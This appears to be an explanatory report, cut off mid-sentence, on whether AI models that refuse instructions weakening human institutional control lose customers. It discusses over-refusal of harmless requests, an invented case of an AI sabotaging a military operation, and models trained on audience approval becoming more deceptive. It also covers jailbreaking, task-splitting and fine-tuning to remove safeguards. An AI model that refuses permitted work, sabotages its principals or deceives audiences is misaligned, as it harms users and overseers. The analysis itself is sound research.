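# Competitive disadvantage and user defection from AI that refuses disempowering instructions

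## Why refusing a disempowering instruction may cost an AI its users

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the people these systems depended on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea as a contrast to the more familiar scenario in which an AI system abruptly takes control. In this account, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply, until people can no longer steer the result.

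A developer could try to protect people's collective control over their institutions by training a model to refuse, or at least question, instructions that weaken it. But whoever gave the instruction still wants the work done and can often get it from someone else, so the developer may lose a customer without making the institution any better protected.

### How competition pushes people out

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that people keep large systems in line with their interests. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other comes from the fact that these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content regardless of its laws. AI that does the work of officials and soldiers, and produces the wealth that the state taxes, weakens this second kind of control even if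 the laws stay the same.

Once a machine is cheaper or faster than a person, competition pressures decision-makers at every level to replace the person, and those who refuse fall behind those who do it. Even if each AI system pursues exactly the goals its operator gave it, the system as a whole can move away from what people want.

Suppose caseworkers at a city agency decide housing benefit claims, and anyone they turn down can appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision. The agency then instructs an AI to decide all claims and remove the appeal step. Replacing the caseworkers removes a good deal of implicit control, since an official who finds a rule senseless can complain to a superior, apply it leniently or talk to a reporter. Ending appeals also removes an explicit control, because appeals protect individual claimants and let the agency and the elected council above it see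 where the rules go wrong.

Competition affects such an office less directly than a firm, because no rival agency is going to take over the city's claimants. The pressure would come through the budget, when a neighbouring city processes claims at a fraction of the cost and the council asks why its own agency cannot. The competitive claim therefore applies less well to public bodies than to businesses, and even for businesses it is a forecast based on incentives. The conference version of the paper is labelled *Position*, meaning that it argues for a view. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. If progress stalled at systems that handle routine claims but fail on unusual ones, the agency would still need caseworkers, and the pressure to remove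 them would ease.

### Terms for the benefits office

The agency is the AI's principal, the person or organisation whose instructions the AI acts on. An AI often has several principals, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks their instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. If a software contractor built the agency's claims system, the contractor is the developer and the agency's manager is the user, so the contractor's instructions take priority where the two conflict. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who restrict end users too heavily to do worse in an open market. The same reasoning suggests that a company whose model refuses too much will also do worse.

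A disempowering instruction is one that, if carried out, would reduce people's collective ability to steer or correct their institutions. Removing the appeal step qualifies. Letting an AI decide claims does not obviously qualify, provided that a person still hears appeals and the council can inspect the results. An instruction to turn down one claimant unfairly would wrong that claimant but leave the means of correction in place. Disempowering instructions are hard to recognise because one office without appeals is only a small loss. Kulveit and colleagues fear the combined loss when thousands of offices remove appeals for their own local reasons, but an AI working for any one of them sees only a routine efficiency project.

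A protective disposition is a trained tendency to refuse, limit or question disempowering instructions. In the benefits office, the AI might decline the whole job, build the decision system but leave the appeal in place, or ask the manager whether the law allows the city to abolish appeals.

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. Suppose the manager asks the AI to delete an appeal form from the website because a newer one has replaced it, and the AI refuses because the request mentions removing an appeal. The refusal protects no claimant and gives the agency a good reason to look for another supplier.

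### Three routes of defection

A principal defects by moving to another provider, an open-weight model or a modified system, either after a refusal or in expectation of one. Moving to a rival provider is the simplest route, particularly if the contractor's software can switch between companies' models. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, an essay on how the trained dispositions of AI systems will affect society, gives a military example in which an AI judges an operation unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the AI's maker of building an ideological weapon, and the armed forces replace the AI with a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. The scenario is invented, and sabotage is a much stronger provocation than a polite refusal.

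An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The agency could run such a model on its own servers, or pay a firm to do so, and the model's maker could not watch the work or cut off the service. But the agency would need hardware and technical staff.

The third route is a system with its safeguards removed. Forethought lists several methods: jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model complies despite its training; dividing up the task; altering the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model; and fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Dividing up the task would be easy here. The agency could ask for a claims system in one conversation and for a simpler workflow with one fewer step in another. Some of these methods let the principal stay with its original supplier, which then keeps its revenue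 even though the refusal has protected nobody.

Users can also defect before any refusal. An agency that expects objections may choose a compliant supplier from the start. This leaves no refused request in the logs, so a count of users who leave after a refusal misses these customers.

### Model refusals and contract limits

A customer may be unable to get an AI to do something because the model refuses or because its maker's terms prohibit it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. A refusal that results from such training happens during the conversation, when the customer makes the request.

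Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including businesses that use Claude through a cloud provider. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit the service, or end access. In addition to training the model and enforcing the policy, Anthropic uses real-time safeguards that can block certain outputs. OpenAI similarly has a Model Spec for its models and separate usage policies for the people who use them.

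The agency meets a refusal in the middle of a task, when its manager can only argue with the model, but its lawyers can read a contract term before signing and bargain over it. The maker can also waive a term for a large customer without retraining the model. Enforcing a term depends on detecting violations, because the model may still carry out a forbidden task. Anthropic reported in its *2026 Usage Policy update* that state media outlets and government propaganda offices had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which its policy already prohibited. The company gathered the scattered rules into a new section, published it on October 8 and put it into force on November 12. Nobody could count on changing a model's trained habits that quickly.

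The two kinds of limit also differ in whether they survive copying. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals until someone trains them out, but a threat to end access has no effect on an agency running its own copy. A customer may also sometimes be able to get a model with a different disposition from the same supplier. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some models it builds for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A contract dispute between a customer and a maker is therefore good evidence about how customers respond to a maker's limits, but only indirect evidence about how they respond to a model's refusals.

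### What developers already ask of their models

In their published guidance, leading developers ask models to refuse help with illegitimate seizures of power. According to the blog Open Thinkering's account of Claude's constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators, and wants it to resist aiding illegitimate concentrations of power even when Anthropic makes the request. OpenAI commits to red lines against using its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 revision left those red lines unchanged. These rules fit a coup or a rigged election, but they fit the benefits office badly because the agency has lawful authority over its claims process, its manager acts openly, and the motive is to save money. One could argue that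 abolishing appeals erodes civic participation, but a model would have to read that phrase broadly to refuse on that ground.

The 2026 revision does not clearly close the gap. OpenAI announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* as a move towards good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. One of its five values is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which applies more to individuals than to councils or courts. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what future society should choose. A model that followed this warning might well tell the manager what the city loses without appeals, and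 then carry out the instruction.

### What a refusal prevents and what it costs

Suppose that a refused task would have done harm *h*. Principals get a share *q* of such tasks done elsewhere anyway, and this share is the leakage. Done elsewhere, the task does harm *h′*, which may be larger or smaller than *h*. On average, each refusal then avoids

harm avoided = *h* − *q* · *h′*

To use invented numbers for the benefits office, let *h* be 100 wrongly rejected claims a year that an appeal would have put right. If four out of five agencies get the same result elsewhere (*q* = 0.8, *h′* = *h*), the expected harm after a refusal is 80 claims, so refusing reduces the harm by 20%. If the replacement system is worse, with *h′* = 1.5*h*, the expected harm is 0.8 × 150 = 120 claims, so refusing increases the harm. The break-even point is *q* = *h*/*h′*, which is two thirds in the second case. If *h′*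 is no larger than *h*, the break-even point is at least 1, and since *q* cannot exceed 1, refusing cannot increase the expected harm.

Refusal therefore backfires only if the replacement is more harmful than the original, however high the leakage rate. The replacement could be more harmful if the agency ends up with a cruder model that makes more mistakes and keeps no records for a later inquiry. It could also be less harmful, because the substitute is slow to set up or because the refusal prompted someone in the office to ask whether abolishing appeals was wise. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's document, flatly rejects the suggestion that capable open models make such rules irrelevant. The formula supports that rejection whenever *q* is below the break-even point, though the benefit may be small.

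The formula is incomplete. It compares refusal only with full compliance, but an AI that built the claims system and kept the appeal might do less harm than either. It also covers only the refused task, so if the agency moves all its other work to a less careful system, the formula should include any extra harm in that work. Finally, it treats each office separately, which works poorly for gradual disempowerment. The hundredth city to abolish appeals may matter more than the first, because by then few places are left where anyone can see how appeals worked.

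The maker's cost is a separate calculation:

expected cost per customer = refusal rate × chance of leaving × customer value

A maker might have a thousand customers like the agency, each worth $200,000 a year. If 2% of them meet a refusal during the year and a tenth of those leave, the maker loses two customers and $400,000, or $400 for each customer it started with. This figure does not measure leakage. An agency can send one refused job elsewhere and keep its contract, which is leakage at no cost to the maker. Another can leave in anger and then drop its plan to abolish appeals, so the maker loses $200,000 a year and the claimants keep their right to appeal. Over-refusals add to the maker's losses without preventing any harm.

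Disempowering instructions may differ most from other refused requests in how often a model would refuse them. Forethought argues that constitutional crises are too rare for market pressure to directly shape how an AI behaves in them, so good behaviour there may cost a company very little. That argument holds for coups but much less well for work such as benefits administration, where cutting out human steps is ordinary and lucrative. A model that objected each time would face such requests constantly, often from its largest customers. If competition from rivals threatens this kind of restraint, the threat is greatest in this kind of work. The chance that a refused user will leave is harder to estimate, and the closest measurements come from chatbot users who were refused for quite different reasons.

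## How chatbot users react to being refused

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can rephrase it, give up on it or try another product. Comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer can give a misleading estimate of how often refusals drive people away, because the two groups asked for different things. Someone who types an obscene prompt to see what happens may leave after one reply, whatever it contains. If chatbots refuse such prompts more often than ordinary ones, refusals will seem to drive people away even if they have no effect.

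A company could run an experiment in which its model refuses a random half of all risky requests and answers the rest, but it would then be deliberately answering requests it considers harmful. A business that builds its product on another company's model could not run this experiment, because it doesn't control when the model refuses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing chat logs as a substitute.

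### A natural experiment in chat logs

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in the next. In one of Kireyev's examples, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for the synopsis of a cartoon episode in which a girl hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the requests were identical, chance in effect decided which users were refused.

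Kireyev applied this idea to 354,127 conversations with 15 models, from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors in 2023 could pick a model from a list. The WildChat conversations used here date from 2023 to 2025 and come from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. A language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or an answer, and Kireyev measured whether the user then sent another message of any kind. Kireyev kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, since that is where refusals occur.

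The effect that Kireyev wanted to measure is

effect = share of refused users who wrote again − share of the same users who would have written again after an answer

The logs show what share of refused users wrote again. The share who would have written again if they had been answered can't be observed, so it has to be estimated from users who asked for much the same thing and got it. The simplest way is matching, which pairs each refused conversation with an answered one whose prompt has nearly the same meaning and risk score. But matching discards every conversation without a close match, so Kireyev used all the conversations for the main estimate. He used statistical models to predict how likely each prompt was to be refused and how likely the user was to write again after an answer. The predicted chance of writing again serves as a benchmark for each refused user. Kireyev then used the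 answered conversations to correct that benchmark, giving more weight to those with a higher predicted chance of refusal.

For one of the nine refused cartoon requests, the user had a predicted 29% chance of sending another message if the chatbot had answered. The user left, which lowers the estimate. The user who did get the synopsis had a predicted chance of 37% and also left. This suggests that the predictions for such prompts are too high, so this conversation raises the estimate again. Averaging over all 36,410 conversations in this group, Kireyev found that a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points.

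Users refused by Koala-13b, an early chat model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than users who got an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked for, the gap fell to 3 points and could not be distinguished from zero.

### Seven losses and six unclear results

Some models appear in more than one collection of conversations, so there are 19 estimates for the 15 models. Of these estimates, 13 were precise enough to interpret, and seven of those show a significant loss. The seven cover six models because GPT-4o appears twice.

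| Model | Conversations | Change in the chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
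| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

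"General" means a sample of WildChat's ordinary traffic, and "risky" means an extra sample of prompts with a risk score. Among the six results without a significant loss, the interval for GPT-4.1-mini is so narrow that any real effect must be tiny, but the interval for GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts is wide enough to include a loss of 11 points. Llama-13b, also among the six, is the only model in the table without any training as a chat assistant. Kireyev interprets its result as a sign that users react to the refusals of safety-trained models in particular. That interpretation is fragile, because Llama-13b showed a small but significant loss of 2.4 points when a different classifier labeled the refusals. Of the seven losses that were significant under the first classifier, all but Vicuna-13b's remained significant under the second.

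These figures can't be used to rank the models, because how many users a model loses per refusal depends partly on who is asking. GPT-4o lost more than twice as many users per refusal in ordinary traffic as in the risky sample. The loss shrank across three successive versions of GPT-4, but that does not necessarily mean refusals became more tactful, since the versions served different users in different months and the intervals around their estimates overlap.

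The maker's total loss also depends on how often the model refuses. GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 refused 16% of the conversations in its sample, so a loss of 13.4 points per refusal comes to about 2.2 fewer continued conversations per hundred. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had the largest loss per refusal but refused only 4% of the time, so it lost about 0.7 per hundred.

Kireyev's method works only if the model refuses some requests and answers comparable ones, which limits its use for studying protective dispositions. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and so predictably that too few comparable answers remained for a precise estimate. If a model reliably refused to abolish appeals against benefit decisions, there would be no answered requests to compare with the refused ones. Kireyev's figures describe borderline requests that the model might just as well have answered,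 and users may react differently to a refusal that never varies.

The comparison could also miss something that affects both the refusal and the user's next step, such as a phrase typical of people trying to trick the model. Kireyev tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the results. For six of the 13 estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. A weaker factor would overturn several of the others.

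### Users who retry instead of leaving

GPT-3.5-turbo is the exception, since its users seemed more likely to write again after a refusal. But the same people had often submitted the same prompts many times, and when Kireyev accounted for this, the interval for the increase widened to include zero, though the increase would look statistically significant if every conversation were treated as independent. When Kireyev compared only conversations by different people, the estimated increase fell from 8.2 points to 1.9.

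Users who continued after a refusal were mostly trying again. After refusals by GPT-3.5-turbo, 41% of their next messages were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request, for instance by telling the model to play a character without rules.

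Users elsewhere also usually retried. Kireyev used a language model to classify 3,046 messages that users sent after refusals across all 13 groups. Of the messages containing text, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to manipulate the model into complying, compared with 6.5% that tried manipulation after an ordinary answer. Continuing a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the user is content. For example, if an AI twice refused to help the manager of a benefits office remove the appeal step, then complied on the third attempt, its maker's records would show a retained customer. Kireyev regards the measured losses as a lower limit on how much refusals reduce satisfied use.

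The measure can also overstate how many users a refusal drives away. Even when the model answered, only about four in ten users in the largest group wrote again. Some users who are refused paste the same prompt into a new conversation, and Kireyev's method still counts the first conversation as a loss. About 93% of the conversations in the largest group came from internet addresses that appear in it more than once. Kireyev states that the study measures losses within a conversation, not cancelled accounts. WildChat was free, LMSYS was a research demonstration, and both attracted enthusiasts and testers. People who have paid for a year's subscription or connected a model to their own software have more reason to put up with a refusal.

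### Votes between two replies

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, lets users see how two models answer the same prompt, whereas a user who closes a conversation may never find out what another model would have written. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, receives replies from two models picked by the site, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for neither. The site reveals the models' names only afterward, so a maker's reputation for caution cannot influence the vote.

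Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with one prompt and two replies. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. An ethical refusal is based on grounds such as safety, legality or decency, for example when someone asks how to hack a computer. A technical refusal is based on a limitation of the model, such as being unable to look up today's gold price.

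Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, lost 33% and tied in the rest. Ethical refusals won 8% and lost 51%, while technical refusals won 16%. Against ordinary replies, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. The gap remained after Pasch accounted for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies, so it is not just that weaker models refuse more. With these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

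Ethical and technical refusals both leave users without what they asked for, so something else must explain the extra penalty for ethical ones. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal implies a judgment about the user, while a technical one only admits a limitation. The votes don't include reasons, so this remains a guess, but it is consistent with another result. Replies that voiced an ethical concern and then did the task won 38% of their comparisons overall and 27% of those against an ordinary reply. Users accepted a warning much more readily than a refusal. Similarly, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of different ways to refuse, found that users reacted most mildly to partial compliance.

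Users were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. For requests involving illegal activity, the figure was 15%. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to unflagged prompts, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and many of these were probably over-refusals.

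The moderation tool would leave most disempowering instructions unflagged, because it flags content such as violence, hate and crime, and a lawful request to simplify a claims process contains none of these. The manager who makes the request is also unlikely to see it as dangerous. Users would probably dislike such a refusal about as much as a refusal to tell a joke, but neither Pasch nor anyone else has tested this on Arena.

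The votes probably overstate how readily a customer would leave. An Arena visitor can choose the other reply with one click, while an agency that changes suppliers has to sign a new contract and test a new system. But an agency with a budget to meet has a stronger motive to get the work done elsewhere than a visitor for whom little depends on the answer.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to model market shares. Proprietary models gave better replies and held larger shares than open-source models, but they also refused more often. In the market model, these refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts, because users prefer a mediocre answer to a refusal. If every model had to follow the same moderation rules, the proprietary models could gain share. This supports the idea that refusals push users towards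 open-weight models, at least for the requests that are refused. Because the market model is built on votes, it cannot measure whether those users would also move the rest of their work, which matters more for a developer's revenue.

### False answers preferred to no answer

Customers form their opinion of a product over many exchanges, not the single one that an Arena vote covers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 599 people in the United States each rated an AI system's responses to 18 general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Some of the answers were correct and others were deliberately false. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four, with or without a reason.

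In every group that received refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. On average they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so believing the false answers doesn't fully explain why they preferred them to refusals.

Short explanations made users more satisfied with refusals only when refusals were rare. Among participants who met two refusals, giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who met four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. If this pattern holds for protective dispositions, giving reasons could soften a model's occasional objection to removing human review, but would stop helping with a customer who hears them every week.

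At the end, participants rated the overall system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. These ratings did not differ between the groups, except that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. Most participants disliked the refusals but did not rate the system lower because of them. This is a reason not to treat Pasch's 8% as a forecast of how many customers would stay.

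Refusing also did not make participants trust the system more. They thought the answers it did give were no more accurate than those of a system that answered everything. This result offers little support for the idea that a company can win customers through a reputation for care.

The refusals in this experiment expressed uncertainty, not ethical objections. Pasch's results suggest that ethical refusals might have annoyed people more and affected the overall ratings. The participants were also paid to rate answers to questions someone else had chosen, so they lost nothing when the system declined, unlike a manager whose project has stalled. Neither this experiment nor the studies of logs and votes included instructions to weaken people's control over an institution. Users' ratings of disempowering conversations are more relevant, but they too mostly concern what an individual wants from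 a chatbot.

### Cancelled subscriptions

There is little evidence on whether over-refusal makes paying customers cancel. The evidence for 2026 is mostly press articles and collections of complaints, and most of it concerns Anthropic's Claude. *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* (Adorno, 2026) lists lecturing as one reason for leaving, along with usage limits and weak image and video features, but gives no figures for how many people left over each. The clearest wave of cancellations in the article was a response to watermarking, not refusals. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future models would add an invisible watermark to the text they write, and users said on social media that they were cancelling.

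Complaints on the technology forum Hacker News show a similar pattern. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected posts by programmers who had cancelled Claude or the coding tool Cursor and moved to OpenAI's Codex or the Chinese model DeepSeek. The programmers blamed prices, unannounced model changes and unreliable apps. Refusals also came up, and one complaint was that the model used up a paid allowance while refusing and lecturing.

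Two weeks later, over-refusal was the most prominent complaint in the same blog's *‘Responsible AI at Work’*. The AI Downside described a user whose free version of Claude would not draw Sonic the Hedgehog, a copyrighted character, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all did. The user had evidently tried the competitors, but comparing four free products is different from moving a subscription, and the blog did not count how many people switched. People who post complaints are also a poor sample of all customers.

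In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026), a writer and paying user, describes Claude refusing to help with a story in which aliens present evidence against religious claims, even after Grush explained that it was fiction. Grush then entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, which wrote the scenario without objection. This was an informal version of Kireyev's natural experiment, and Grush found the inconsistency worse than the refusal. In a poll attached to the article, 36% of 168 respondents agreed that Claude had become far too preachy, while 39% reported no problems. Grush had already considered moving to Gemini because it offered better value, but had stayed because Claude was better at following long conversations. The refusals weakened that reason to stay, but were one of several considerations.

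When a company suddenly changes a model's guardrails, it could compare cancellations in the weeks before and after. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned with new guardrails in the summer of 2026, and Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, reported mixed reactions among developers. Those reactions do not show how many users cancelled, and companies have little reason to publish the figures that would.

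An older result suggests that a few bad experiences may be enough to drive users away. According to Kireyev, researchers who studied a bank's chatbot in 2020 found that about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. Those failures were not ethical refusals, and it is impossible to tell how much they contributed without knowing how many customers experienced the same failures and stayed.

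There is even less evidence about business customers. A company that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model could apply Kireyev's method to its own logs for about 30 cents per thousand conversations, then check its subscription records to see whether refused users later cancelled. The method currently stops at the user's next message, so linking refusals to cancellations would take additional work. In a large organisation, the employee who meets the refusal is often not the person who chooses the supplier. The procurement office may renew a contract because the price is good even though the benefits manager is furious with the model, or the head of the agency may replace a model that the manager is happy with.

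## What users and markets reward

Users' dislike of refusals does not show whether they like a model that tells them what they want to hear or makes their choices for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the new paper measures what happens to individuals.

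### Grading the conversations

Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

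In one of Anthropic's examples, a user fears they have a rare disease because of some common symptoms. Anthropic rates the potential for distorted beliefs as "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and as "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

One Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger Claude model graded the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's grade, but this is a loose test because the scale has only four levels.

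| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user routinely leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

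About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Users had usually asked for the answers they got, such as whether a partner was manipulative or exactly what to write to an ex, and they seldom objected to them. A model that withheld such answers would often have had to decline an explicit request.

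### Ratings before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues graded the disempowerment potential of more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions.

The pattern changed where the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings fell well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They also fell when users had apparently adopted value judgments that weren't their own. But users who had taken on false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated their conversations above average.

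The fall in ratings is less informative than it looks, because the researchers identified harmful actions and judgments partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret will tend to give poor ratings. Users who regretted a message but never came back to say so don't appear among these cases. The high ratings for false beliefs are more troubling, because a user who doesn't know anything went wrong has no reason to complain or leave.

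The higher ratings at the time could also reflect who gives ratings and why. People who click the rating buttons are not typical users, and someone looking for reassurance may rate more generously than someone debugging code. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, which makes this explanation less likely, but they could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Kireyev's study of refusals came closer to that comparison by matching similar requests.

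Training models directly on such ratings would probably push them towards taking over people's judgment. Makers often train instead with a preference model, which scores replies by predicting which ones people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so this kind of training neither rewarded the behaviour much nor removed it.

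### Individual judgment and collective control

The manager of the benefits office who tells an AI to abolish appeals would probably count as fully empowered on this scale, because the manager understands the situation, wants the savings and gets the system they asked for. The claimants lose something, but they take no part in the conversation and cannot rate it. The initial filter might also have discarded the exchange as technical work, and the sample contained no business traffic. The rates in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how often people give disempowering instructions.

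Sharma and colleagues propose a link between the two kinds of disempowerment. They argue that before AI replaces people outright, people will compete against teams of humans and AI. If the humans in those teams have handed over their judgment and the teams still win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while people nominally remain in charge. In the benefits office, a caseworker who approves whatever the AI recommends would no longer notice a senseless rule or complain about it, so the office would lose much of the protection its staff provide, even though it kept them. This is a prediction, and the conversations do not test it. The researchers also note that gradual disempowerment could happen without much individual disempowerment.

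The ratings are still evidence about a maker's incentives. Even when a model's deference harms users, they don't rate it lower at the time. A manager who abolishes appeals suffers little of the harm and may never regret the decision, so there is even less reason to expect the manager to give higher ratings to a model that objects.

### Training models to win an audience

A thumbs up comes from the person who gave the AI its instruction. In sales and politics, that person wants to persuade someone else, and the audience decides whether the work has succeeded. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies what happens to a model when its training rewards success with the audience.

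El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for an Amazon product, campaign statements for a congressional candidate, or social media posts about a news article. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on two versions and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, while GPT-4o checked the messages for deception.

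The second method generally won more contests, with these results:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over 50% (points) | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
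| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

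The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Llama's sales pitches became 14% more likely to mislead, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The increase was far larger for Qwen's social media posts, at about 31 more false posts per thousand. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14% rise, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

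El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies. Again, the models became more successful, and misrepresentation and populism increased on average. But disinformation did not increase on average in the election task, and on social media it rose in only one of four training runs. The evidence that competition produces exaggerated marketing and populist rhetoric is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces false news.

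Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But they judged only the text. A customer who receives a watch case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, and a seller who expected that would have less to gain from the false claim.

This experiment bears more directly on collective control than the Claude ratings do, because misled voters are less able to hold a government to account. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. But El and Zou did not test whether a model that refuses disempowering instructions would stop refusing under similar pressure. If a maker trained a claims system on agency managers' satisfaction, replies that carried out an order would presumably score higher than replies that questioned it, and the system would learn to question orders less. A maker can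 restrict some training of this kind on its own servers. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material, but no such check applied to the open-weight models.

### When competition forces honest advice

Competition can also work in the user's favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who seeks advice from several AI providers, each wanting to steer the user towards something different. Collina and colleagues prove that the user can do as well as they would with a perfectly aligned AI, even if no provider shares the user's goals.

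The main condition is that the providers' biases cancel out. More exactly, there must be some weighted average of the providers' goals that matches the user's goal:

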